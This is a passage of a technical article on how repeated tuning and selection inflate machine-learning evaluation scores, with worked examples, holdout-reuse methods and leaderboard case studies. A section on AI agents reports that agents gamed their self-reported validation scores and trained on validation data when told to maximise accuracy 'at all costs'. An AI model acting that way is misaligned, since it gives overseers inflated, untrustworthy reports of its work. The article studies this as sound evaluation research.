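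Even without deliberate selection, the models' labels led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses with the most capable models and 50% with the smallest. Missed effects were more common than false positives. A researcher free to choose any combination of model and prompt could have found a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, and could have reversed the direction of a true effect in 68.3% of cases.

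Prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion, compared with 21% for the characteristics of the task and 8% for how well the model labelled the texts. Choosing among prompts after seeing the results still isn't safe, because a choice that matters little on average can change a result near the significance threshold, where error rates approached 70%. The 94.4% figure comes from varying models and prompts together, so it doesn't show how much difference prompts alone could make.

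An effective number of comparisons would not fully solve this problem. It corrects for the search only if the local p-value is valid, and a model that mislabels one party's texts more often than the other's can make that p-value wrong even without a search. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. They also recommend registering the model and prompts in advance and reporting every combination tried. *Prompt-Hacking* (Kosch and Feger, 2025) recommends the same for prompts.

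## What if each trial is chosen after seeing earlier scores?

Bonferroni's correction and the maximum-statistic test both assume that the list of runs doesn't depend on the scores. But developers usually look at the first results, abandon what did badly and build the next run from what did well, which is called adaptive tuning. Davies's bound can allow for this if the search stays within a fixed continuous range, but most tuning also involves new prompts, new data and new code. Although positive correlation among runs makes the effective number of comparisons smaller than the number of runs, adaptive tuning can make it larger, in extreme cases by many orders of magnitude.

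### One hundred random guessers

Suppose an evaluation set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a developer submits 100 runs that answer every question by tossing a coin. Each run has a true accuracy of 50%, and its score has a standard error of 1.58 points. The best of the 100 should score about 54%.

The developer then combines the 100 guessers into one more run. If a guesser scored below 50%, the developer reverses all its answers, which turns a score of 48% into 52%. The new run answers each question by the guessers' majority vote. It scores about 60% on these questions but only 50% on new ones.

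A score of 60% is about 6.3 standard errors above 50%, so the local p-value is about 2 in 10 billion. A Bonferroni correction for 101 runs raises it to about 2 in 100 million, which would still look like overwhelming evidence of skill. The developer would need more than three billion independent guessers to get a score this high by picking the best one.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a similar attack on the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. That version discards the guessers that score below half instead of reversing them, and would reach about 57% here.

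### Why the error grows faster

For runs fixed in advance, the chance that one score is more than ε above its true value is at most exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of items. By the union bound, the chance that any of k scores is that far off is at most k × exp(−2nε²). Setting this to δ and solving gives:

ε = √(ln(k/δ) / (2n))

The error therefore grows only as √(log k / n).

The first step of this argument doesn't hold for the majority vote, because the developer used the scores on these items to construct the vote. After the reversals, the average guesser scores 51.26%, so on a typical item the right answer gets about 2.5 more votes than the wrong one. The standard deviation of that margin is about 10 votes, so the majority is right with probability Φ(0.25), or 60%.

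With k guessers, the right answer leads by an average of 0.8 × k/√n votes, with a random spread of √k. The lead divided by the spread is 0.8 × √(k/n), so when k is much smaller than n, the vote's score is too high by about 0.32 × √(k/n).

| Random guessers | Best single guesser | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 99% |

For yes-or-no questions, the worst-case error grows as √(k/n). *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows that the worst-case error is smaller when questions have more possible answers. With m possible answers, it is at most roughly the larger of √(k/(mn)) and k/n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

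Ordinary tuning methods can have the same effect as submitting coin tosses. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records, 10,000 holdout records and 10,000 variables, all pure noise. The analyst kept a variable only if it correlated strongly enough with the label in both sets, and in the same direction. A simple classifier built from the 500 strongest variables scored over 63% on the holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%. The score was inflated because checking each variable against the holdout gave the analyst thousands of small hints about the holdout's labels.

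### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a program called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout. For each model the analyst submits, the program does the following:

1. It compares the model's average score on the training set with its average on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus some random noise, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
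3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The idea of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one record. An analyst who learns little about individual holdout items can't tailor a model to them. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and still let the analyst find real patterns when the data contained them.

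The number of models it can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided few of them overfit. But for 200 models, a budget of ten, a tolerance of 4 points and 95% confidence, the constants in the theorem imply that the guarantee needs a holdout of about 93 million items. The simulation used only 10,000, with looser settings than the proof requires.

The training score is also a poor first estimate for a modern network that has memorised its training examples, so every submission would show a large difference and use up the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that the guarantee holds for any other source of first estimates, so a developer could use a second, openly visible evaluation set instead.

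### The Ladder

In Blum and Hardt's method, the developer chooses a step size, such as 1 point. If a new run beats the best score so far by more than that step, the method returns the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the developer can't tell whether the new run was slightly better or far worse.

This defeats the majority vote because new records are rare. Among 100 random guessers, only about five would set one even without a minimum step, so the attacker learns very little about the rest.

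Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submissions scored on n items, the error in the best score grows at most as the cube root of log(kn)/n. No method can guarantee better than √(log k / n), even when all the submissions are fixed in advance. Blum and Hardt's guarantee is weak on small evaluation sets. With 1,000 items, 100 submissions and 5-point steps, it allows an error of more than 30 points.

A more practical version sets the step to one standard error of the paired difference between the new run and the previous best, which is about 0.9 points in the earlier 200-run example. When Blum and Hardt attacked this version in a simulation with 4,000 labels, the error stayed within the range expected from picking the best of the random guesses. They also replayed 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle competition and got nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. That competition had little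 overfitting to prevent, so the replay mainly shows that the method did little harm. The one-standard-error rule is a heuristic that doesn't correct for repeated testing, so a new record doesn't establish a significant improvement.

The main drawback is that developers lose feedback. A developer who removes a component to see whether it matters will usually get the old best score back and learn almost nothing. Somebody with several accounts can also get more information than the method is designed to reveal. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) presents a new attack on earlier leaderboard algorithms and an algorithm that withstands it better.

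### Information as a count

Both remedies work by limiting what the developer learns from the evaluation set. If everything the developer has learned fits into b bits, there are at most 2^b possible histories. Each history leads to one next run, so at most 2^b runs could follow, and the developer can apply Bonferroni's correction to all of them. Blum and Hardt count histories this way in their proof.

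The majority vote depends on 100 bits, one for each decision whether to reverse a guesser. There are 2^100 possible majority votes, and the coin tosses determined all of them before any scoring. Correcting for 2^100 comparisons gives a margin of about 19 points, which covers the actual error of 10.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, replace the number of possible histories with a finer measure. Let T be the result that the analyst chooses to report, φ the full set of results that the analyst could have reported, and σ the standard error of each. Then:

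bias ≤ σ × √(2 × I(T; φ))

I is the mutual information, which measures how strongly the choice depends on the noise in the results. If the analyst chooses T without looking at the data, I is zero and there is no bias. If the analyst picks the best of m equally good, independent runs, each is equally likely to win and I equals ln m. The bound is then σ√(2 ln m), which approaches the true expected maximum as m grows. Because e^I equals m in this case, e^I acts as an effective number of comparisons for any other way of choosing.

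This number falls when one run is truly better than the others. Suppose one of 100 runs would win on 90% of possible evaluation sets and the other 99 would split the remaining wins equally. The information is then 0.78, and e^0.78 is about 2.2. The limit on the bias falls from 3.0 standard errors to 1.25.

e^I doesn't necessarily fall when runs are correlated. In the earlier example of 200 equally good runs with a correlation of 0.8, each run is equally likely to score highest, so e^I is 200. The bound on selection inflation is then 4.7 points, while the actual inflation is 1.8. Applying the bound only to the part of each score that the runs don't share lowers it to 2.1 points.

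Information is a useful measure for adaptive tuning because it adds up across steps, as Russo and Zou prove, so the corresponding counts multiply. A yes-or-no answer can at most double the count. For a system with 70% accuracy, an exact score on 1,000 items carries up to 5.9 bits and can multiply the count by about 60. Twenty exact scores could raise the count above 10^35, compared with about a million for 20 yes-or-no answers. These are upper limits, and a developer who ignores most of the detail in the scores will stay far below them.

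Adding random noise to each score also limits the information it reveals. If the scores are normally distributed and the added noise has ten times the variance of the score's own error, each answer multiplies the count by at most 1.05. After 100 answers, the count is at most about 117. But in the running example, the scores the developer sees would be off by about 4.6 points, too much to detect a typical improvement. Russo and Zou show that well-chosen noise reduces the growth in error from √(k/n) to k^(1/4)/√n.

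A developer usually can't calculate I for a real project, because it depends on which system they would have chosen on other evaluation sets, and a person can't repeat their decisions without remembering the first round.

### Describing a model to a referee

In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) count the bits needed to describe the final model to an expert referee, so they don't have to reconstruct the search. The referee knows everything the field had discovered before the test set existed, but nothing discovered later. If a description of b bits lets the referee reproduce the result, the model is one of at most 2^b that descriptions of that length could specify, however many models researchers tried.

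For a classifier with an observed error rate on N images, the bound is the value of p that solves:

p = observed error + √(2 ln 2 × p(1 − p) × (b + 16.6) / N)

The 16.6 allows for 95% confidence and for descriptions of different lengths. Arora and Zhang applied this to ResNet-152, an image classifier whose top five labels missed the correct one for 4.49% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They described the model in 426 bits, which gives an upper bound of 7.39% on its true error. In effect, they corrected for 2^426 comparisons, or about 10^128, and still got a useful bound.

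The weak point is that Arora and Zhang had to decide what their imaginary referee already knew. In arriving at 426 bits, they assume the referee is familiar with AlexNet, an influential 2012 classifier whose training methods ResNet-152 inherited. They argue that AlexNet's design was independent of the 2012 test set because its developers worked on the 2010 data. They don't assume that the referee knows batch normalisation, a later technique that may have become popular because it did well on ImageNet, so describing it takes about 100 bits. They also had to choose how many bits to count for an English phrase.

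| Referee knows AlexNet? | Cost of English text | ResNet-152 description | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 bit per character | 426 bits | 7.39% |
| Yes | 10 bits per word | 556 bits | 7.89% |
| No | 1 bit per character | 729 bits | 8.49% |
| No | 10 bits per word | 1,032 bits | 9.49% |

More than doubling the length raises the bound by only 2.1 points, so the result doesn't depend heavily on these choices. A more serious problem is that nobody gave the description to a real referee. If the description omits a detail that the result depends on, the count is too low.

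The bound is also too loose for most tuning decisions. DenseNet-264, another classifier, had an error of 5.29% and a bound of 8.08%, so the method can't establish which of the two models is better. On an evaluation set of 1,000 items, even if a system with 70% measured accuracy could be described in 100 bits, its true accuracy could still be about 20 points lower under the bound.

### Choices that would have been different

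A developer can have a multiple-comparisons problem after running only one test, if they chose that test after seeing the scores. Suppose half the evaluation items cover mathematics and half cover language. The developer sees a larger gain on one half and tests only that half at the 5% level. If there is no real improvement, the chance of a false claim is 9.75%, the same as for two independent tests. The log contains only one test, but the developer would have tested the other half if it had shown the larger gain.

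Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that choosing an analysis after seeing the data is common in science. They distinguish it from "fishing", in which a researcher runs many tests and reports the best. Researchers accused of fishing often reply truthfully that they ran only one analysis. Gelman and Loken think this answers the criticism only if the researchers would have run the same analysis on different data. Their reason is that a p-value by definition depends on what would happen with other data, though they acknowledge that it may seem unfair to criticise people for analyses they never ran.

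One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a 2013 study that linked men's arm size, in combination with their social class, to their views on redistributing wealth. In the American sample, the result became significant only after the researchers dropped two survey questions as unreliable. Gelman and Loken accept that such a decision can be perfectly reasonable, but this one depended on the data.

Developers make similar decisions when they clean an evaluation set. Suppose a run gets 700 of 1,000 items right, and the developer checks the 300 failures for errors in the answer key. Removing ten faulty items raises the score to 70.7%. The developer didn't look for faulty items among the 700 successes, and might have removed different items if a different run had scored highest. Fixing the cleaning rules before seeing any scores would avoid the problem. Gelman and Loken add that these choices matter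 much less when real differences are large and measurements are precise.

### AI agents that tune against a validation score

AI agents can now run long tuning searches in which they write code, train models and choose each experiment after seeing earlier validation scores. On MLE-bench, a benchmark built from machine-learning competitions, agents win medals based on their scores on a hidden test set. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments by Toledo and colleagues in which choosing each agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points.

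*AIRA_2* attributes the gap partly to using the same validation set both to guide the search and to choose the final submission, and partly to agents gaming their self-reported scores. It also notes that bugs can inflate validation scores. The gap of 9 to 13 points probably overstates the harm from adaptive tuning, because choosing by test score also selects for luck on the test set. Even an agent that had never overfitted its validation set would win more medals if its submission were chosen by test score.

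Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found much less overfitting when agents had no control over scoring. They gave agents based on Claude Opus eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. The agents ran for up to several hundred rounds and could see validation scores but not the validation data. On all eight tasks, validation scores stayed close to scores on a hidden holdout throughout.

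Bertran and colleagues also replaced the imaginary referee with a real one. After an agent found a good model, another agent summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result from only that summary and the training data. For 38 of 41 models, it beat the original score or came within 5% of it. With no summary, it matched only the first model in each search, so the summaries carried useful information.

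This supports the idea that successful strategies are simple enough to contain little information about the particular validation items. The formal guarantee is still weak, and it covers only the reproduced model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token summary allows an error of about 20 points on 5,000 items. The test with a fresh agent may also be biased, because Claude could have seen some of the validation data during its original training. Bertran and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain their results but don't rule it out.

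In another experiment, the agents learned only whether each new model beat the previous best. On all eight tasks, their holdout scores matched or slightly exceeded those of agents that saw full scores. The loss of feedback, which is the Ladder's drawback for a human developer, therefore did these agents little harm. The result also fits Blum and Hardt's suggestion that reused test sets often stay reliable because many people check only whether a new model clearly beats the old one.

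The yes-or-no answers make the possible histories easy to count. With 50 submissions, there are about 14 million ways to reach a seventh improvement, so a developer who corrected for 50 comparisons would be correcting for far too few. On 5,000 items, the margin of error is about 2.8 points for 50 fixed runs and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement. A tighter version of the calculation gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points across the five classification tasks. The actual gaps between validation and holdout scores were 0 to 1.9 points.

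These tasks had between 5,000 and 50,000 validation examples, except for a language-modelling task with 5 million tokens. The results are therefore weak evidence about tuning on a benchmark with a few hundred items, where chance affects each score much more.

The same agents overfitted badly when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". For several tasks, the researchers also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels to make memorisation more rewarding. The validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score for 38 of 102 models, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. Fresh agents with 128-token summaries failed to reproduce any of these 38 inflated scores, as well as the scores of 6 of the other 64 models.

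## How inflated are reported results in machine learning?

Researchers can measure selection inflation directly by keeping a test set out of the search, then comparing the selected run's score on that set with the score used to select it. These comparisons have found average inflation from about 0.1 points to more than 3. Much of the variation comes from the size of the evaluation sets and how many runs had a real chance of being selected. Tuning a new method more thoroughly than its baseline is a separate problem and can lead to a false conclusion however large the evaluation set is.

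### Searches that end with a worse model

If luck raises every run's score by the same amount, the developer still chooses the right system. The harm comes when the developer replaces a good run with a luckier but worse one, which Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call overtuning. At each point in a search, the current leader is the run with the best validation score so far. For accuracy, their definition amounts to:

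overtuning = best true accuracy of any leader so far − true accuracy of the current leader

Suppose the first setting has a true accuracy of 80%. The search moves to a setting with a true accuracy of 84%, then to one that scores higher on the validation set but has a true accuracy of only 83%. The overtuning is the 1 point lost in the last move. Dividing it by the largest gain, 4 points, gives a relative overtuning of 0.25, which means the search lost a quarter of its progress. A relative value above 1 means the final setting is worse than the first.

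Schneider and colleagues calculated these values for seven published collections of searches, mostly on tabular data. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their gain. About 10% ended with a setting worse than the first. These percentages leave out the 38.5% of searches in which no leader improved on the first setting by at least 0.001 (0.1 points of accuracy), because dividing by a gain near zero gives unstable ratios. At least 6% of all the searches therefore ended worse than they began, and some of the excluded searches may have too.

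One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches had some and over 15% ended worse than they began. Part of the measured overtuning may be luck, because the "true" accuracies came from finite test sets. The best earlier leader is the one with the highest of several test scores, so its score is somewhat inflated.

To find out what makes overtuning more likely, Schneider and colleagues fitted statistical models to 14,400 random searches of 500 settings each. The table converts some of their coefficients into multipliers. An entry of 0.5 would mean half the odds of any overtuning, or half the relative overtuning when some occurs.

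| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Size when it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Repeated cross-validation instead of one validation set | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| ROC AUC instead of accuracy | 2.1 | 0.80 |
| Log-loss instead of accuracy | 1.2 | 0.46 |

Longer searches overtune more, though the increase levels off. More data and repeated cross-validation make overtuning less frequent and less severe. The choice of metric has mixed effects. Compared with searches that use ROC AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, searches that use accuracy overtune less often but lose more performance when they do.

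Overtuning and selection inflation can move in opposite directions. In searches that used a single validation set and ROC AUC, Nagler and colleagues' method of giving each setting its own random split widened the gap between the winner's validation and test scores by 5.5 points, but brought the winner's test performance 0.6 points closer to that of the best setting tried.

### How far tuned scores exceed test scores

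Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), measured the gap itself on 64 tabular datasets. They repeated each search 100 times per dataset, trying 250 combinations of algorithm and settings each time. They compared random search with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to predict which settings are worth trying next. The validation sets had at most 600 examples.

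With Bayesian optimisation, the winner's validation accuracy was on average 3.3 points too high on datasets with two classes and 2.9 points too high on those with more. The median excess was 2.3 points for both. On the Adult dataset, a two-class problem, the excess was 2.2 points with a single validation set and 1.3 points with 10-fold cross-validation, which averages scores over ten different splits.

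Part of this gap comes from picking the highest of many scores, which Schröder and colleagues call selection-based overfitting. The rest is adaptive overfitting, where the optimiser learns which settings happen to do well on these particular validation examples. They isolated adaptive overfitting by averaging the gap over all the settings proposed at the same step of the 100 repeated searches, whether or not those settings scored highest in their search. Since this average involves no selection, it should be zero at every step of a random search.

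Under Bayesian optimisation, the average gap grew during the search, reaching about 0.8 points on the Adult dataset. After a Bonferroni correction, the growth was statistically significant on 41 of the 48 classification datasets but only 3 of the 16 regression datasets. More validation data reduced the selection-based part of the gap faster than the adaptive part. Bayesian optimisation found better models than random search, but its winners' scores were 1.1 times as inflated as random search's with 100 validation examples and 3.3 times as inflated with 5,000.

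A more recent experiment gives less cause for concern. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) compared several search methods over up to 200 evaluations. Validation and test results improved together, with only small gaps between them late in the search.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) compared tuning on the test set with the standard practice of tuning on a validation set. They trained 36,000 models, using eight architectures on each of five datasets, with 30 repetitions for each architecture and dataset. In each repetition, they drew a new data split, trained models with 30 random settings, and chose one model by its validation score and one by its test score. They then compared the test scores of the two chosen models.

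If the validation and test sets are the same size, the model tuned on the validation set and the one tuned on the test set are equally good on average, and the validation-tuned model's test score is unbiased. The average difference between their test scores is then exactly the selection inflation from tuning on the test set.

| Dataset | Examples available for all splits | Average inflation, in points | Range across architectures |
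|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 60,000 | 0.1 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 9,594 | 0.6 | 0.20 to 0.85 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 4,076 | 1.3 | 0.99 to 1.58 |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 4,000 | 1.1 | 0.72 to 1.56 |
| RTE (textual inference) | 2,767 | 1.8 | 1.26 to 2.81 |

The inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between repetitions for 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and dataset, so Fregonara and colleagues describe it as mild. But averaging over many repetitions reduces run-to-run variation without reducing the inflation, so a bias of half a standard deviation can still mislead a careful comparison. The experiment also used only random search, which can't adapt to earlier scores.

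In a bachelor's thesis, *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning*, Agbaria (2026) found a similar effect of validation set size. In 480 searches with four language models of up to 33 million parameters, the winner's validation accuracy was about 0.2 points too high on a sentiment task with 8,980 validation examples and almost 0.9 points too high on BoolQ, a reading task with 1,257 examples. Overtuning was much smaller, at 0.04 points on the sentiment task and 0.28 points on BoolQ.

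### Estimating inflation on a public leaderboard

A leaderboard usually has no second test set, so Xu and colleagues estimate how inflated the leader's score is by resampling the existing tasks. The maximum-statistic test isn't suitable for this because it treats every entry as equal to the baseline. That assumption makes the test safe, but it would exaggerate the inflation on a leaderboard where most entries are truly weaker than the leaders.

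Ordinary resampling from the uncentred scores has the opposite problem. Suppose two systems are equally good, but one leads by 2 points through luck. Resampling treats the 2-point lead as real, so the lucky system wins most of the resamples and the contest looks less close than it was. Xu and colleagues reduce this error by drawing fewer tasks than the leaderboard has, which makes the noise larger relative to the observed lead. For the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the method works as follows:

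1. Draw 268 tasks at random with replacement, keeping every system's result on each task. The number 268 is 500 to the power 0.9, rounded down.
2. Find the system with the highest score on those tasks, and subtract its score on all 500 tasks.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, to return from the noise of 268 tasks to that of 500.

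The method lowers the two leaders' scores by 0.9 points, from 79.2% to 78.3%. Xu and colleagues prove that it removes the main part of the bias as the number of tasks grows, provided that the size of each resample, as a share of the full set, shrinks toward zero. Here each resample has 268 of the 500 tasks, more than half, so the practical evidence matters more than the proof.

In one check, Xu and colleagues used half of each benchmark's tasks to choose a leader and the other half to score it. Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the average bias from 1.41 points to 0.21. Other ways of resampling the real leaderboard gave adjustments of 1.12 to 1.20 points, so the 0.9-point adjustment may be slightly low.

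The adjustments for first place on the 14 benchmarks ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Six of them show what makes the difference.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Adjustment, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.20 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 0.18 |
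| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 |

The Retail and Telecom tests, which simulate customer service, have the same number of tasks and systems, but the adjustment is 12 times as large for Retail. Five of the seven systems on Retail are too close to separate, whereas one system clearly leads on Telecom. Scores near 100% are also less noisy.

The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The median increase was 0.8 points, or four tasks, so a typical increase was too small to establish progress without a paired test. The seven new record holders could still have been better than their predecessors, because the previous records were inflated too and two systems tested on the same tasks share much of their luck. When Xu and colleagues grouped systems whose plausible ranks overlap,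 13 of the 173 systems were in the top group.

The adjustment corrects only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for tasks that leaked into training data, entries tuned on the leaderboard, or results that developers chose not to submit.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Unpublished results became a public controversy in 2025. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts these votes into ratings, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model there and published the rating of only one. They counted 27 versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

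Singh and colleagues simulated how much choosing the best of several versions raises the rating, but their reported results are inconsistent. In their summary, testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, while in the detailed account, testing 20 adds about 50. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation between versions would have to be about 65 points to produce the first result and about 27 to produce the second.

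In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulated spread was arbitrary and unrelated to real Arena data. The objection is strong because the assumed spread determines the result. The simulation also gave the versions different true abilities, so some of the simulated gain would be a real improvement.

In a live experiment, Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. Both sides are right. If the published intervals of about ±21 points are at the usual 95% level, two identical models should differ by at least 17 points about one time in four. But a company that publishes only the higher rating benefits from that noise,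 and the best of 27 identical copies would be rated roughly 20 points too high.

Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

LMArena itself estimates that choosing among 50 versions with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points. This implies a standard error of about 5 points, half that of the Aya-Vision-8B ratings. LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as new votes arrive, since only the votes collected before the choice are biased. If all votes count equally, 3,000 new votes would halve an 11-point bias. If a company tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena planned to label the ratings as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. By the same arithmetic, about 6.6 of the 11 points would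 remain then.

The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena says that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit versions, subject to capacity. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first replies on Twitter didn't address companies' ability to withhold their weaker scores. New votes can correct the published rating without showing how many other versions the company tried.

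### Old test sets that held up

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues looked for adaptive overfitting on heavily reused image test sets. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection process as closely as they could, then scored existing models on them.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" tested existing models on newly collected test sets and found that accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Those drops are far too large to be explained by ordinary selection inflation. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the best of 1,000 equally good, independent models with 95% accuracy would score only about 0.7 points above its true accuracy.

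Adaptive overfitting could in principle cause a drop that large, but it should have hurt the newest models most, since their developers had the most earlier results to learn from. Instead, the models kept nearly the same ranking, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop to differences between the old and new images.

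Their comparison would not detect inflation that raised every model's score equally. Fregonara and colleagues found that tuning on the test set raises all models' scores nearly equally, but by only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10. When they scored their chosen CIFAR-10 models on Recht and colleagues' new images, the difference between the test-tuned and validation-tuned models was within the noise.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. During a competition, Kaggle scores each submission on one part of the test data and displays the result. It bases the final ranking on a second part, whose scores are hidden until the end. Competitors who had overfitted the first part should have done noticeably worse on the second. Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting,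 even though competitors had submitted repeatedly.

### Why the estimates differ

Inflation of 2 points on one evaluation set and 0.2 points on another may reflect the same amount of selection. We can compare them by converting each to an effective number of comparisons, using the expected-maximum definition.

| Search | Items | Scores compared | Inflation, in points | Standard error, in points | Equivalent independent runs |
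|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, from Schröder and colleagues | 500 | 250 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 7 to 8 |
| BoolQ, from Agbaria | 1,257 | 300 or more | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2 to 3 |
| Sentiment, from Agbaria | 8,980 | 300 or more | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2 to 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, from Xu and colleagues | 500 | 173 | 0.9 | 1.8 | About 2 |

The standard errors are approximate because they use typical accuracies for each task. Agbaria's searches trained 30 models each but also kept the best checkpoint of each model, so they compared at least 300 scores.

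The inflation varies elevenfold when measured in points but less than threefold when measured in standard errors, so most of the difference between the sentiment task and the Adult dataset comes from how precisely each evaluation measures performance. Precision also explains how Schröder and colleagues could find gaps of several points on a few hundred examples while researchers found almost none on CIFAR-10.

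The equivalent numbers are far below the number of scores compared, because similar runs tend to get lucky or unlucky together and many runs are too weak to win. These data can't separate the two effects, though the contrast between Tau2 Retail and Telecom suggests that weak runs have a large effect. The Adult search may have the highest number because a larger share of the settings tried by Bayesian optimisation could plausibly win.

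Because these numbers match the average inflation, they are too small for correcting a p-value.

### When only one method gets the tuning

Several studies found that published improvements shrank or disappeared once researchers tuned the older methods as carefully as the new ones. In 2017, Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom used large-scale automatic tuning to compare designs for language models. A well-tuned LSTM, a type of network from the 1990s, beat newer designs that earlier papers had reported as better.

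Mario Lucic and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2018 about generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce realistic images while a second learns to detect the fakes. With enough tuning and random restarts, most variants scored similarly, and none consistently beat the original.

In 2020, Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim examined metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together. Papers had claimed large advances over several years, but the improvements were marginal at best when the methods were compared under equal conditions. In 2021, Lorenzo Brigato and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, weight decay and batch size of a standard image classifier. The tuned classifier outperformed several specialised methods, according to Fregonara and colleagues.

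Hochlehnert and colleagues' 2025 re-evaluation of reasoning models is a recent parallel, but it standardised the evaluation and didn't retune the baselines.

More test items don't solve this problem, just as they don't when a developer compares the best of ten seeds with a single seed. Suppose two methods are equally good, and for both, the true accuracies of randomly chosen settings have a standard deviation of 2 points. A researcher who tries 100 settings of the new method and 5 of the old should expect the new method to win by 2.7 points. The selected system really is better, so a correction for multiple comparisons would rightly accept it. But it would be a mistake to credit the new method, because the advantage came from the extra tuning.

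Fregonara and colleagues tested another form of unequal treatment by tuning one architecture on the test set while its competitors used the validation set. This let 18 of the 40 models overtake at least one competitor in the average results. When all the architectures used the test set, the average rankings changed only on MRPC and CoLA. On each of these datasets, two adjacent architectures with practically the same accuracy swapped places. The best architecture stayed first on all five datasets. Tuning every architecture on the test set still inflated the accuracy estimates, but it gave a sound basis for comparing the architectures.

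## How should a tuned result be corrected and reported?

Unequal tuning is a flaw in the design of a comparison, and a developer can avoid it only by giving every method the same search. Selection luck is easier to correct afterwards, provided the developer kept the right records. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. State the claim, including the score, the baseline, and whether the claim concerns one trained model, a setting or a whole training method.
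2. Decide which runs belong to the search.
3. Log every run with its result on each item, including runs that nobody expects to report.
4. Test the selected system on fresh items if there are any. If not, use the maximum-statistic test. If item results are missing, fall back on a count that is certainly large enough.

Developers should complete the first two steps before seeing any scores, because someone who already knows the winner can always find a claim and a scope that suit it.

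### A sweep of 6,000 runs

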